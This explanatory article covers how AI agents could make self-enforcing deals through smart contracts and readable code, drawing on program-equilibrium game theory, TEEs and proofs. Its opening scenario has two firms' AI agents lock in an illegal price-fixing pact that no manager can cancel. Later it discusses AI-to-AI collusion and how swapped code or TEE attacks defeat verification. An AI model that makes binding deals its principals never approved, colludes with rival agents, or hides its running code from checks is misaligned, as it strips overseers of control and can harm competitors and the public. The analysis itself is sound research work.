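# Self-enforcing commitments between AI agents through code and smart contracts

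## Agents, principals and binding promises

A self-enforcing deal is an agreement that the parties' own code, or a contract's code, carries out without a court or other outside enforcer. AI agents are AI systems that act for someone and can sign, pay, run code and deal with other agents. They could make self-enforcing deals by letting each other read their code, or by locking money and rules into a program that neither side controls.

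For example, two rival electric bicycle makers might each use an AI agent to buy the same battery cell from one supplier. When both agents bid freely, they push up the price for both firms, so they agree that neither will bid more than $40 per cell this quarter. To back the agreement, each agent moves $100,000 of its firm's money into a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and transfers them according to rules in its code. If an oracle (a service that reports outside facts to the program) reports a bid above $40, the bidder's deposit goes to the other firm. Otherwise, both deposits are returned at the end of the quarter. The program has no cancel function, so neither firm can pull out, even if a manager discovers the deal the next day and objects. A court would probably not enforce the agreement, since a pact between rival buyers to keep a price down may well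 be an illegal cartel.

The case is invented, but parts of it exist. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). At a developers' event in Abu Dhabi that October, agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid each other for services in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, without a human approving the purchases. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) put the day's total at more than $1,000. The event was closer to a demonstration than to commerce, because the agents' wallets were preloaded with credits and the host covered the transaction fees.

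Negotiating binding terms is further off. PYMNTS writes in *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) that agents for buyers and suppliers "may eventually" bargain over payment dates and discounts. Cognizant, an IT services company, writes in *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) that agents that complete such transactions are not yet practical, partly because people do not trust them to negotiate binding prices. In its own demonstration, a fixed program rather than a language model sets the price halfway between the seller's minimum and the most the buyer could have to pay, and money moves only after the consumer approves. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) expect the current path to lead to a vast agent economy that emerges spontaneously, is closely connected to the human one, and runs at scales and speeds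 beyond direct human oversight.

### Principals and the gaps in their instructions

Economists call the person or organisation for whom an agent acts the principal, which here means each of the two bicycle makers. An agent may not act in its principal's interests. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why by comparing designing an AI agent to writing a contract. The specification of an AI system's rewards, like a contract, never covers every contingency. An agent may therefore optimise very well while its designer remains unsure exactly what it is optimising. A firm that buys an agent from a developer has a further problem, because it adds its own incomplete instructions to the developer's.

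Suppose each bicycle maker told its agent to secure cells at the lowest cost and wrote nothing about pacts with competitors. The $40 deal arguably follows that instruction, but perhaps neither firm's lawyers would have allowed it.

### Why a promise needs something behind it

If an agent merely says that it will not bid above $40, a rival bidder has little reason to rely on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as a step by which an actor binds itself to a course of action, so that going back on it is impossible or costly. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the first will follow through. An agent that would forfeit a deposit by bidding above $40 is bound, but its commitment is not credible if the rival cannot see the deposit. A rival may also believe a bluff, even though the bluffing agent is not bound.

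The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard explanation of why someone might want fewer options. In an example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows this valuation and so doubts any refusal to go higher. The buyer then makes an irrevocable, enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000, he forfeits $5,000. At any higher price the house would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than it is worth to him. He would now refuse to pay more, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw this idea at work continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

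The bet has two weaknesses that software deals share. If the seller cannot see the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. If the third party is easy to reach, the seller can offer them a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten, if they refuse, to sell at $16,000, which would leave them with nothing to collect.

Delegation can bind a bargainer just as the bet does. Schelling imagines a buyer who acts for a board of directors and has authority to pay at most $16,000, while the board cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the buyer's limited authority is an advantage. Practical limits restrict how stubborn a principal can make a human delegate. Hadfield and Koh point out that these limits are weaker for AI agents, whose preferences a principal could in theory choose freely, and they warn that principals who compete to make their agents more stubborn could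 destroy the gains they are bargaining over.

Unlike the commitments discussed so far, which work against the other party, a promise works in the other party's favour, but it needs backing just as much. Schelling observes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which nobody would want for its own sake but which allows a company to borrow or sign a contract. Without such backing, deals that would help both sides can fail. His bleakest example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. In the bicycle case, the deposit takes the place of the lawsuit. The deposit also has to depend on something observable. Schelling illustrates this with vote-buying, where a secret ballot means the briber can pay only for the election result and not for the vote itself. Similarly, a program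 can hold a deposit against a recorded bid of $41 but not easily against a lack of good faith.

### Two games

Much of the reasoning about such deals uses two small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For the purchasing agents, cooperating means keeping to $40 and defecting means outbidding the rival. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

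| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four values are usually called the temptation to defect alone (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Both players therefore defect and receive 1 each, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

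Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only their own choice. A player who switches alone from mutual defection lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

The structure is common in trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of Bill and Rose, who each own a cap and would each prefer the other's. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, yet both would gain from the swap. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the first known experiment on the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, while studying games in which the players cannot make binding agreements. A self-enforcing deal would remove that assumption.

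Merely going first does not help, because the other player will defect whichever move the first player visibly commits to. The first player then receives 0 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. A conditional commitment changes the result. If the second player can bind itself to copy the first player's move, and the first player knows this, the first player will receive 3 for cooperating or 1 for defecting, and so cooperates. Schelling notes that if the two must move at the same time, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

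The game of Chicken is named after two drivers who head towards each other, each hoping the other will turn away. In a commercial version, two purchasing agents might each demand first pick of a scarce shipment from a supplier who will sell elsewhere if neither gives way.

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First swerves | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| First goes straight | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

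In this game, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of the other. There are two Nash equilibria without randomising, and in each, one player goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, each player goes straight with probability 1/10, so they crash once in a hundred games on average and each has an expected payoff of -0.1. The payoffs don't determine which player swerves, so moving first is valuable. If one driver visibly disables the steering wheel, the other must choose between -1 for swerving and -10 for crashing. The other driver therefore swerves, and the committed driver gets 1.

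A Stackelberg leader, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is a player who commits first, in view of the others, who then respond. In Chicken the leader wins, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma leading with a fixed choice gains nothing over mutual defection. It matters that the others see the commitment before they choose. Schelling describes bargainers who deal by letter, where a commitment binds from the moment of signing but the other side learns of it only on delivery. Both may sign before either letter arrives. Two drivers who committed this way in Chicken would receive -10 each under the payoffs above.

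### Two devices

An AI agent is a program, so in theory another agent could read its code before dealing with it and check what it will do if the other side keeps its word, which is impossible with a human negotiator. Hadfield and Koh list this among the ways AI agents may differ strategically from people. They note that agents' choices could depend on each other's source code, which would allow mutual cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, through what theorists call a program equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. Current agents are built on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, whose workings remain largely opaque even to their developers.

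The other device binds the agent through its money rather than its mind. A blockchain is a record of balances and transactions. Many computers keep matching copies of it and extend them by a common rule, so no single bank or operator decides which payments go through. Each balance belongs to an address, and whoever holds the private cryptographic key for that address can spend from it. Marino and Juels (2026) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that obtaining an address requires only a pair of keys, so software can hold one as easily as a person can. A smart contract has its own balance on the blockchain, and when users call functions in its code, the code automatically sends assets to other addresses. AgentKit, a toolkit from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, already lets AI agents create wallets, transfer tokens and deploy smart contracts. Marino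 and Juels also write that nobody can change a contract's code after deployment, freeze accounts or reverse transactions. This is too absolute as a general rule, but it fairly describes what the two bicycle makers would face if their agents had built the contract without any exit.

### When a deal binds the principals

The deposits in the example belong to the firms, so either firm can lose $100,000 on a deal that neither approved. Whether the deal binds them depends on four questions.

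1. Could the agent enter it? The agent needs a key and access to funds. A firm may also have set limits on its authority, but a limit that exists only in a policy document will not stop a payment that carries a valid signature.

2. Could the other side verify it? The rival's agent has to see that the deposit is in place and that the code does what its partner claims. Where the deal rests on the agents' own programs, it must also have grounds to believe that the program it read is the one that will actually run.

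3. Does enforcement run without the principals? If a manager must approve the forfeit when the time comes, the rival is relying on that manager and not on the code. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more over to AI agents.

4. Can anyone else undo it? This is the weak point in Schelling's house example, where the seller could pay the third party to call off the bet. For a smart contract the equivalent might be a developer who kept a special key, the company that issues the token in which the agents paid their deposits, or a court that orders the winning firm to hand the money back.

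## How programs that read each other's code can cooperate

Suppose the two bicycle makers drop the deposits and rely on their agents' code alone. Each firm has a program bid for it, and each program receives the other's full source code before bidding. If the firms choose suitable programs, both will keep the price at $40, even if they meet only once and no court or contract enforces the price.

### The program game

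Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in his paper *Program equilibrium* (2004). His definition starts from an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the program game built on it, the players no longer choose between cooperating and defecting. Each submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. Write p₁(p₂) for the action that the first player's program outputs after reading the second player's. The first player then receives

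u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where u₁ is that player's payoff in the ordinary game. The second player's payoff follows in the same way. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game: a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

The definition only makes sense if the programs finish running. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore work with sets of programs in which every pair halts and outputs an action. They also show that any equilibrium of the ordinary game in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium of the program game. Reading code adds equilibria but doesn't remove the bad one, in which two firms both submit a program that always defects and get 1 each.

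The simplest program that adds a good one dates from the 1980s, when Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a version. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. (A program can refer to its own text through a standard programming technique called quining.)

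If both firms submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each firm receives 3. If one firm switches to any other program, the rival's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, which leaves the switching firm with 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither firm can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium.

Cooperation is fragile if it requires the two programs to have identical text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment, which is a note in the code that the computer ignores. The two programs still behave identically in every respect that matters, but their texts differ by a few characters, so both defect and each firm's payoff falls from 3 to 1. Two firms with different software developers would almost certainly have programs with different texts, which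 would then defect. A firm could give its program a list of approved texts, but someone would have to decide in advance, outside the program, which texts belong on it.

### What the folk theorems allow

The same comparison of texts can support many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result that describes every payoff the players could receive in some equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it with two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some pair of independently randomised choices produces them on average. They must also be individually rational, meaning that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could hold them to when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that payoff is 1, since a player who always defects never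 gets less.

Mutual cooperation at 3 each meets both conditions, and so does a much less even deal. Suppose the first firm's program always cooperates with the second firm's program, while the second firm's program defects 60% of the time. The first firm then averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the second averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Each program does this only if the other's text is exactly what it expects, and otherwise defects. If the first firm submits a different program, the second firm's program defects and the first firm gets at most 1, so it does better to accept 1.2. The theorem gives no reason to expect the even split over this one, and which firm gets 4.2 may depend on who commits first.

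Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a related theorem in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain how its set-up differs from Tennenholtz's. Tennenholtz allows programs to randomise as they run. In the 2010 paper the programs are deterministic, but the people who choose them can randomise and can decide whether to reveal their program. Kalai and his co-authors had human institutions in mind, including firms that compete on price and parties to legal contracts.

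### Cooperation by proof

CliqueBot compares texts, but a firm cares about what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues analyse a program that checks behaviour directly, which they call DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") and Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot. It searches all strings of up to k characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which claims about programs are expressed as claims about numbers.

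DupocBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will cooperate too. So if the formal system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot and leave it with the sucker's payoff of 0.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other as long as k is large enough. This outcome is harder to predict, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof would seem to need infinitely many layers, which could never fit into k characters. Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

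The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P itself.

Let P be the statement that the two copies of DupocBot cooperate. If P has a proof short enough for the search, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system can prove this conditional from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. Both copies then find the proof and cooperate.

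Critch and colleagues also outline why the theorem holds in this case, which shows where the apparent circle breaks.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ with the content "if Ψ has a proof, the programs will cooperate". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a self-referring sentence exists.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof and combine it with the content of Ψ, which gives a proof that the programs will cooperate.
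3. Given a proof of cooperation, the programs do cooperate, because of how their code works. So if Ψ has a proof, the programs cooperate. That is exactly the content of Ψ, so the reasoning up to this point is itself a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, the programs cooperate.

Ψ is a finite sentence about itself that replaces an infinite series of proofs about proofs. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching eventually. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length. It guarantees that the programs cooperate when the length limit k is above some value, but it does not specify that value.

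This kind of cooperation does not require identical code, so the bicycle makers' developers would no longer need to agree on every character. Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a version of DupocBot with no limit on the length of proofs, and found that it cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different formal system.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 3 when it could safely have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it, while still cooperating with FairBot and with itself.

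A more practical objection is that testing strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues leave open whether two versions of DupocBot with ordinary proof software could do this on a present-day home computer, and how much the two versions could differ.

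### When the friendlier program does worse

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's default and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. This rule is more generous in one sense, but two copies of CupodBot with a large enough k defect against each other. The argument from Löb's theorem works just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate", since a proof that both will defect makes both defect. Critch and colleagues warn that human organisations which cooperate mainly because they cannot predict each other might begin to defect once they disclose their internal workings.

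The limit on proof length also matters. Against a program that always defects, CupodBot with a limit of 10 characters cooperates and receives 0, because no proof that the other program will defect is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove the outcome. A quick argument from symmetry has a gap. Each program is the other with C and D exchanged, but exchanging the letters in the two programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that both use.

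Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a formal system in which C and D play symmetrical roles. Swapping the two letters throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DupocBot's search for a proof that CupodBot cooperates therefore mirrors CupodBot's search for a proof that DupocBot defects, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected, which is impossible because no program can exploit DupocBot. Both searches therefore fail, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This result holds for every k, but only in this formal system.

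The table combines their results for large k with the payoffs used here. The row program's payoff comes first. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

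A firm choosing between DupocBot and CupodBot would do at least as well with DupocBot against each of the four opponents, and better against two of them.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language whose core program verifies every step of a mathematical proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code in about two months. Because Lean checks each theorem, a reader has to trust the definitions and the underlying software library, but not the agents' reasoning.

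This kind of checking is useful because intuition often fails in this field. Critch and colleagues had also described a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other will defect", and they stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough search, it defects against every program. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false, and in logic an if-then statement with a false first half counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, whatever the opponent does.

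Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's pairing with itself. The other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof fails. One of the nine pairs DupocBot with a program that defects only against the exact text of CupodBot. That program would cooperate with DupocBot because its own search finds nothing, but the proof of this may be too long for DupocBot to find. In that case, DupocBot would defect even though the other program cooperates.

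Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so it also matters which equilibrium players are likely to reach. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the kinds with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, and with ten kinds, 97.5% did. They chose the programs themselves, so these figures are weak evidence of what real firms would submit. They also use cooperation in this game to model collusion between AI systems, which makes the result less hopeful than it sounds.

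### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also find out what another will do by running it. In the obvious version, the first program runs the second with the first's source code as input, then copies the result. If both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, so neither finishes.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded Fair Bot, a simple program that avoids endless mutual simulation. It cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with the Fair Bot's source code as input and copies the resulting action. When two of these programs meet, each nested simulation has the same chance ε of ending the chain with "cooperate", and every program further up copies that answer. The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations, or nine when ε = 0.1.

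A larger ε saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit, because it cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. Suppose a rival's program always defects. The grounded program cooperates with probability ε, giving the rival 5, and otherwise copies the defection, giving the rival 1. The rival's expected payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. Mutual cooperation would have given it 3, so the rival gains nothing by always defecting as long as 1 + 4ε ≤ 3, or ε ≤ 1/2.

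A rival that randomises can do better. Suppose its program cooperates with probability c. The real run and the simulated run receive the same input and use separate random numbers, so the grounded program cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)c, independently of what the rival does in the real run. The rival's expected payoff is

c × 3q + (1 − c) × (5q + 1 − q) = 1 + 4q − c − cq.

Substituting for q, the amount by which this falls short of 3 is

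(1 − c) × [(2 − 4ε) − (1 − ε)c].

The deviation brings no gain only if the part in square brackets is at least zero for every c below 1. That part decreases toward 1 − 3ε as c rises toward 1, so ε can be at most 1/3.

The stricter limit comes from rivals that defect only occasionally. If the rival defects with a tiny probability δ, it gains about 2δ from getting 5 instead of 3. It also loses about 3(1 − ε)δ, because the grounded program copies the defection with probability 1 − ε. The loss is at least as large as the gain only if ε ≤ 1/3. With ε = 0.4, a rival that always defects averages 2.6, less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, but one that cooperates five times out of six averages about 3.02.

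*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses a temptation payoff of 4. With that payoff, defecting adds exactly 1 whatever the other player does, and the limits for constant and randomised defection are the same. A designer who used this limit without checking the payoffs could build a program that rivals would exploit.

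In the same note, Oesterheld tested whether programs with different designs cooperate. DupocBot and the grounded program cooperate with each other, and both cooperate with a program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other's. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Two firms could thus cooperate using different methods, as long as neither requires the other's program to be an exact copy of its own.

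Simulation becomes harder with a third firm. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues also point out that if the first firm's program simulates the second firm's and it defects, the first program cannot determine whether the second firm defected first or was punishing a defection by the third.

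They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many levels of simulation to run, and gives the programs it simulates a shortened sequence, so they run fewer levels and the process eventually ends. Each program can then see who defected at which level. With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no simulation-based program can achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, though their own design still supports cooperation in some three-player games.

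### When simulating the other side costs something

The discussion so far has assumed that simulation is free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another and so learn what the other will do. It examines when this option leads to more cooperation, particularly in games of trust.

An invented example shows how simulation can help. A bicycle maker can pay a supplier in advance or walk away. If it walks away, both get 0. If it pays and the supplier delivers, each gets 3. If the supplier keeps the money without delivering, the supplier gets 5 and the bicycle maker loses 5. Without simulation, the supplier would keep the money, so the bicycle maker walks away. Suppose the bicycle maker can simulate the supplier's program at a cost of 0.5 and pay only if the simulated program delivers. In one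 equilibrium, the supplier delivers 90% of the time, and the bicycle maker simulates 40% of the time and otherwise pays without checking. The bicycle maker averages 2.2 and the supplier averages 3. Some cheating remains because the bicycle maker would stop paying for simulations if the supplier always delivered.

Kovařík and colleagues also show that, outside games of trust, simulation can leave both sides worse off when a player needs to keep a choice hidden. Suppose the supplier can join a venture in which it secretly picks one of two options and the bicycle maker tries to guess which. A correct guess gives the bicycle maker 4 and costs the supplier 2, while a wrong guess gives the supplier 4 and costs the bicycle maker 2. Without simulation, both pick at random and each averages 1. If the bicycle maker can simulate the supplier at a cost of 0.3, the supplier has good reason to stay out,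 which leaves both with 0. In equilibrium, the bicycle maker simulates a third of the time and the supplier joins only one time in ten, so the bicycle maker averages 0.1 and the supplier 0. The bicycle maker would do better if it could show that it had no way to simulate.

### What the theory assumes

All of these results assume that each program receives the exact code that determines the other's action. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an agent built on a large neural network. Simulating the agent does not require understanding the network, but it does require a runnable copy that behaves the same whether or not it is in a simulation.

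Agents can get around this problem by acting through ordinary code that other agents can read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write each agent's strategy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and repeatedly revises its own agent's code in response. They report that this works in several simple coordination games and in a grid world where agents gather food together. But a language model's prediction of what code will do is only approximate, so it lacks the guarantee that DupocBot gets from a proof. A rival could also write code that a language model is likely to misread.

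The code must also stay the same after the other side has read it. Suppose one bicycle maker shows its rival DupocBot but then runs a program that always defects. The rival's DupocBot proves that the code it was shown would cooperate, so it cooperates, and the cheating firm gets 5. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the program game without randomising has exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Hardware that certifies which code is running could make such a change visible.

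Finally, the principal must be unable to swap the program or get around it. In the program game, each firm acts once, when it submits its code. Real firms update their software and edit their agents' instructions, and they can bid by hand or through a second agent. If a bicycle maker can do any of these things unseen after its rival has read its code, the two firms are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, however well the program is written.

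## What AI agents can verify about each other's code

A rival can read short programs like CliqueBot and DupocBot from start to finish, but it can't read an agent built on a large neural network in the same way. The network's weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If one bicycle maker sent the other all of its purchasing agent's weights, the recipient would still know little about how the agent would bid.

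### Why weights do not reveal behaviour

Lin and colleagues have their agents act through ordinary code because one network cannot usefully take another's weights as input. A file of weights is enormous, and many different files describe the same behaviour. If a developer reorders ten neurons in one layer and rearranges their connections to match, the file changes but the network computes the same function. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a version of CliqueBot that compared weights would defect against every ordering but its own.

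Two models with nearly the same weights may not behave similarly either, according to earlier work cited in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what blockchain technology and AI can do for each other.

An agent's bids also depend on more than its model's weights. A line in its prompt such as "go to $45 if stocks fall below one week" can change its bids, as can what its tools return and what it has stored in memory from earlier purchases. A firm can also replace the whole agent after the other side has inspected it, which *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists as one of the obstacles to commitments based on readable code.

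The recipient could instead run the agent through a thousand trial auctions. But Duclaux and colleagues note that a firm can change what its agent does on every input outside the test set without changing the test results. Tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell the real auction from a trial, which is hard to arrange because a real auction involves a live supplier, real money and usually a record of past orders.

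### Hashes

The easiest remedy detects whether a firm has replaced its agent's code. It uses a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the file can compute its hash quickly, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A bicycle maker can publish the hash of its agent today and keep the file secret. If it later discloses the file, its rival can recompute the hash and confirm that the firm has not altered the file since.

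The hash needs to cover the prompt, tool settings and stored memory as well as the weights, or the firm could change the agent's behaviour through whatever it left out. But if the agent adds to its memory after every purchase, its hash changes each time. The rival then has to judge whether each change is harmless, which requires the knowledge of the agent's behaviour that it lacked at the start.

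A hash also doesn't show that the file is the one actually running. Allen and colleagues write that it is not uncommon for an organisation to claim to run one program while others suspect it of running another. Companies that sell access to AI models have an obvious motive to swap models, because a compressed version or smaller imitation costs less to run than the advertised one. A bicycle maker that published the hash of a cooperative agent would have a similar motive to bid with a different agent.

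### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that shields running code and its secrets from the machine's operator. Even the operating system cannot read or alter what happens inside it. Most mobile phones contain one, for example to protect the face data used to unlock the phone. In recent years, Intel and AMD have added TEEs to their server processors, and Nvidia has added them to its chips for running AI models.

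A TEE can also produce a signed statement, called a remote attestation, that lets outsiders check which code it is running. For the bicycle makers, this would work roughly as follows.

1. One firm loads its agent's code, weights and prompt into a TEE, and the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded.
2. The code inside the TEE creates a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key never leaves the TEE.
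3. The processor signs a statement that contains the hash and the public key. It uses a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The other firm checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code it has read. From then on it relies only on messages signed with the agent's private key.

For a small program like DupocBot, attestation would remove one of the main gaps in the theory, because a firm could no longer show one program and run another. It would achieve less for a neural network, because the rival would know exactly which network is bidding but not what it will bid. In either case, the firm could still switch the machine off or place a second bid by hand.

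Running a language model on protected chips now slows it only slightly. Allen and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's protected chips, and almost none for a version with 70 billion. Several companies already sell access to models that run this way.

TEEs were designed to resist hostile software, not someone who can open the machine. Intel's early version, SGX, used memory encryption that also detected tampering. Its successors handle far more memory with less overhead, but identical data now produces identical encrypted data. In an attack called TEE.Fail, the attacker exploits this by placing a device between the processor and its memory and watching for repeated patterns. This is a serious problem for deals between rivals, because a firm that hosts its own agent has physical access to the machine and a motive to cheat.

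The firms could instead both rent machines from a cloud company and rely on its guards and locked data centres. Allen and colleagues describe recent work that adds to the attestation evidence that the machine is a specific registered one in a secured data centre. But the deal would then depend on the cloud company, the kind of outside party that a self-enforcing deal is meant to avoid.

Software attacks have succeeded too. A flaw called ÆPIC Leak left old data in part of the processor where other software could read it. An attacker with no physical access could extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations, which TEEs are supposed to prevent. Buyers also have to trust the manufacturer, because nothing in the design prevents a chip maker working with a spy agency from issuing a valid attestation for a fake TEE.

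### A commitment to forget

TEEs also make it possible for AI agents to commit to forgetting information, which people cannot do. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that a player takes in view of the others. It permanently erases a chosen piece of information, but the player remembers taking it. An AI agent inside a TEE could do something similar if its attested code deletes what it has read and the operator cannot keep a copy.

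Their main example is a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but after inspecting it has no reason to pay. Suppose the battery supplier offers a bicycle maker a charging method for $30,000. The method is worth $50,000 to the bicycle maker if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the bicycle maker thinks it has a 50% chance of working. Without inspecting the method, the bicycle maker would not buy it, because its average value is only $25,000. If the bicycle maker's agent can examine the method inside a TEE and must forget what it saw unless it pays, the agent will buy the method when it works. On average, the bicycle maker gains $10,000 and the supplier receives $15,000.

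Schlegel and Sun suggest other uses, such as an auctioneer that forgets the losing bids so it cannot exploit them later. All of these uses depend on the TEE keeping its data secret. Someone who extracts the charging method through a flaw like ÆPIC Leak will still have a copy after the original is deleted.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof avoids relying on hardware at all. It lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one for an AI model, a firm first publishes a commitment to the model's weights θ, which can be a hash, and a commitment to the input x. It then publishes the output y with a proof that

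y = f_θ(x),

where f_θ is the function that the network computes with those weights. The rival can check the proof with far less work than it would take to run the model, and it never sees the weights. A smart contract can do the same check and refuse any bid that arrives without a valid proof.

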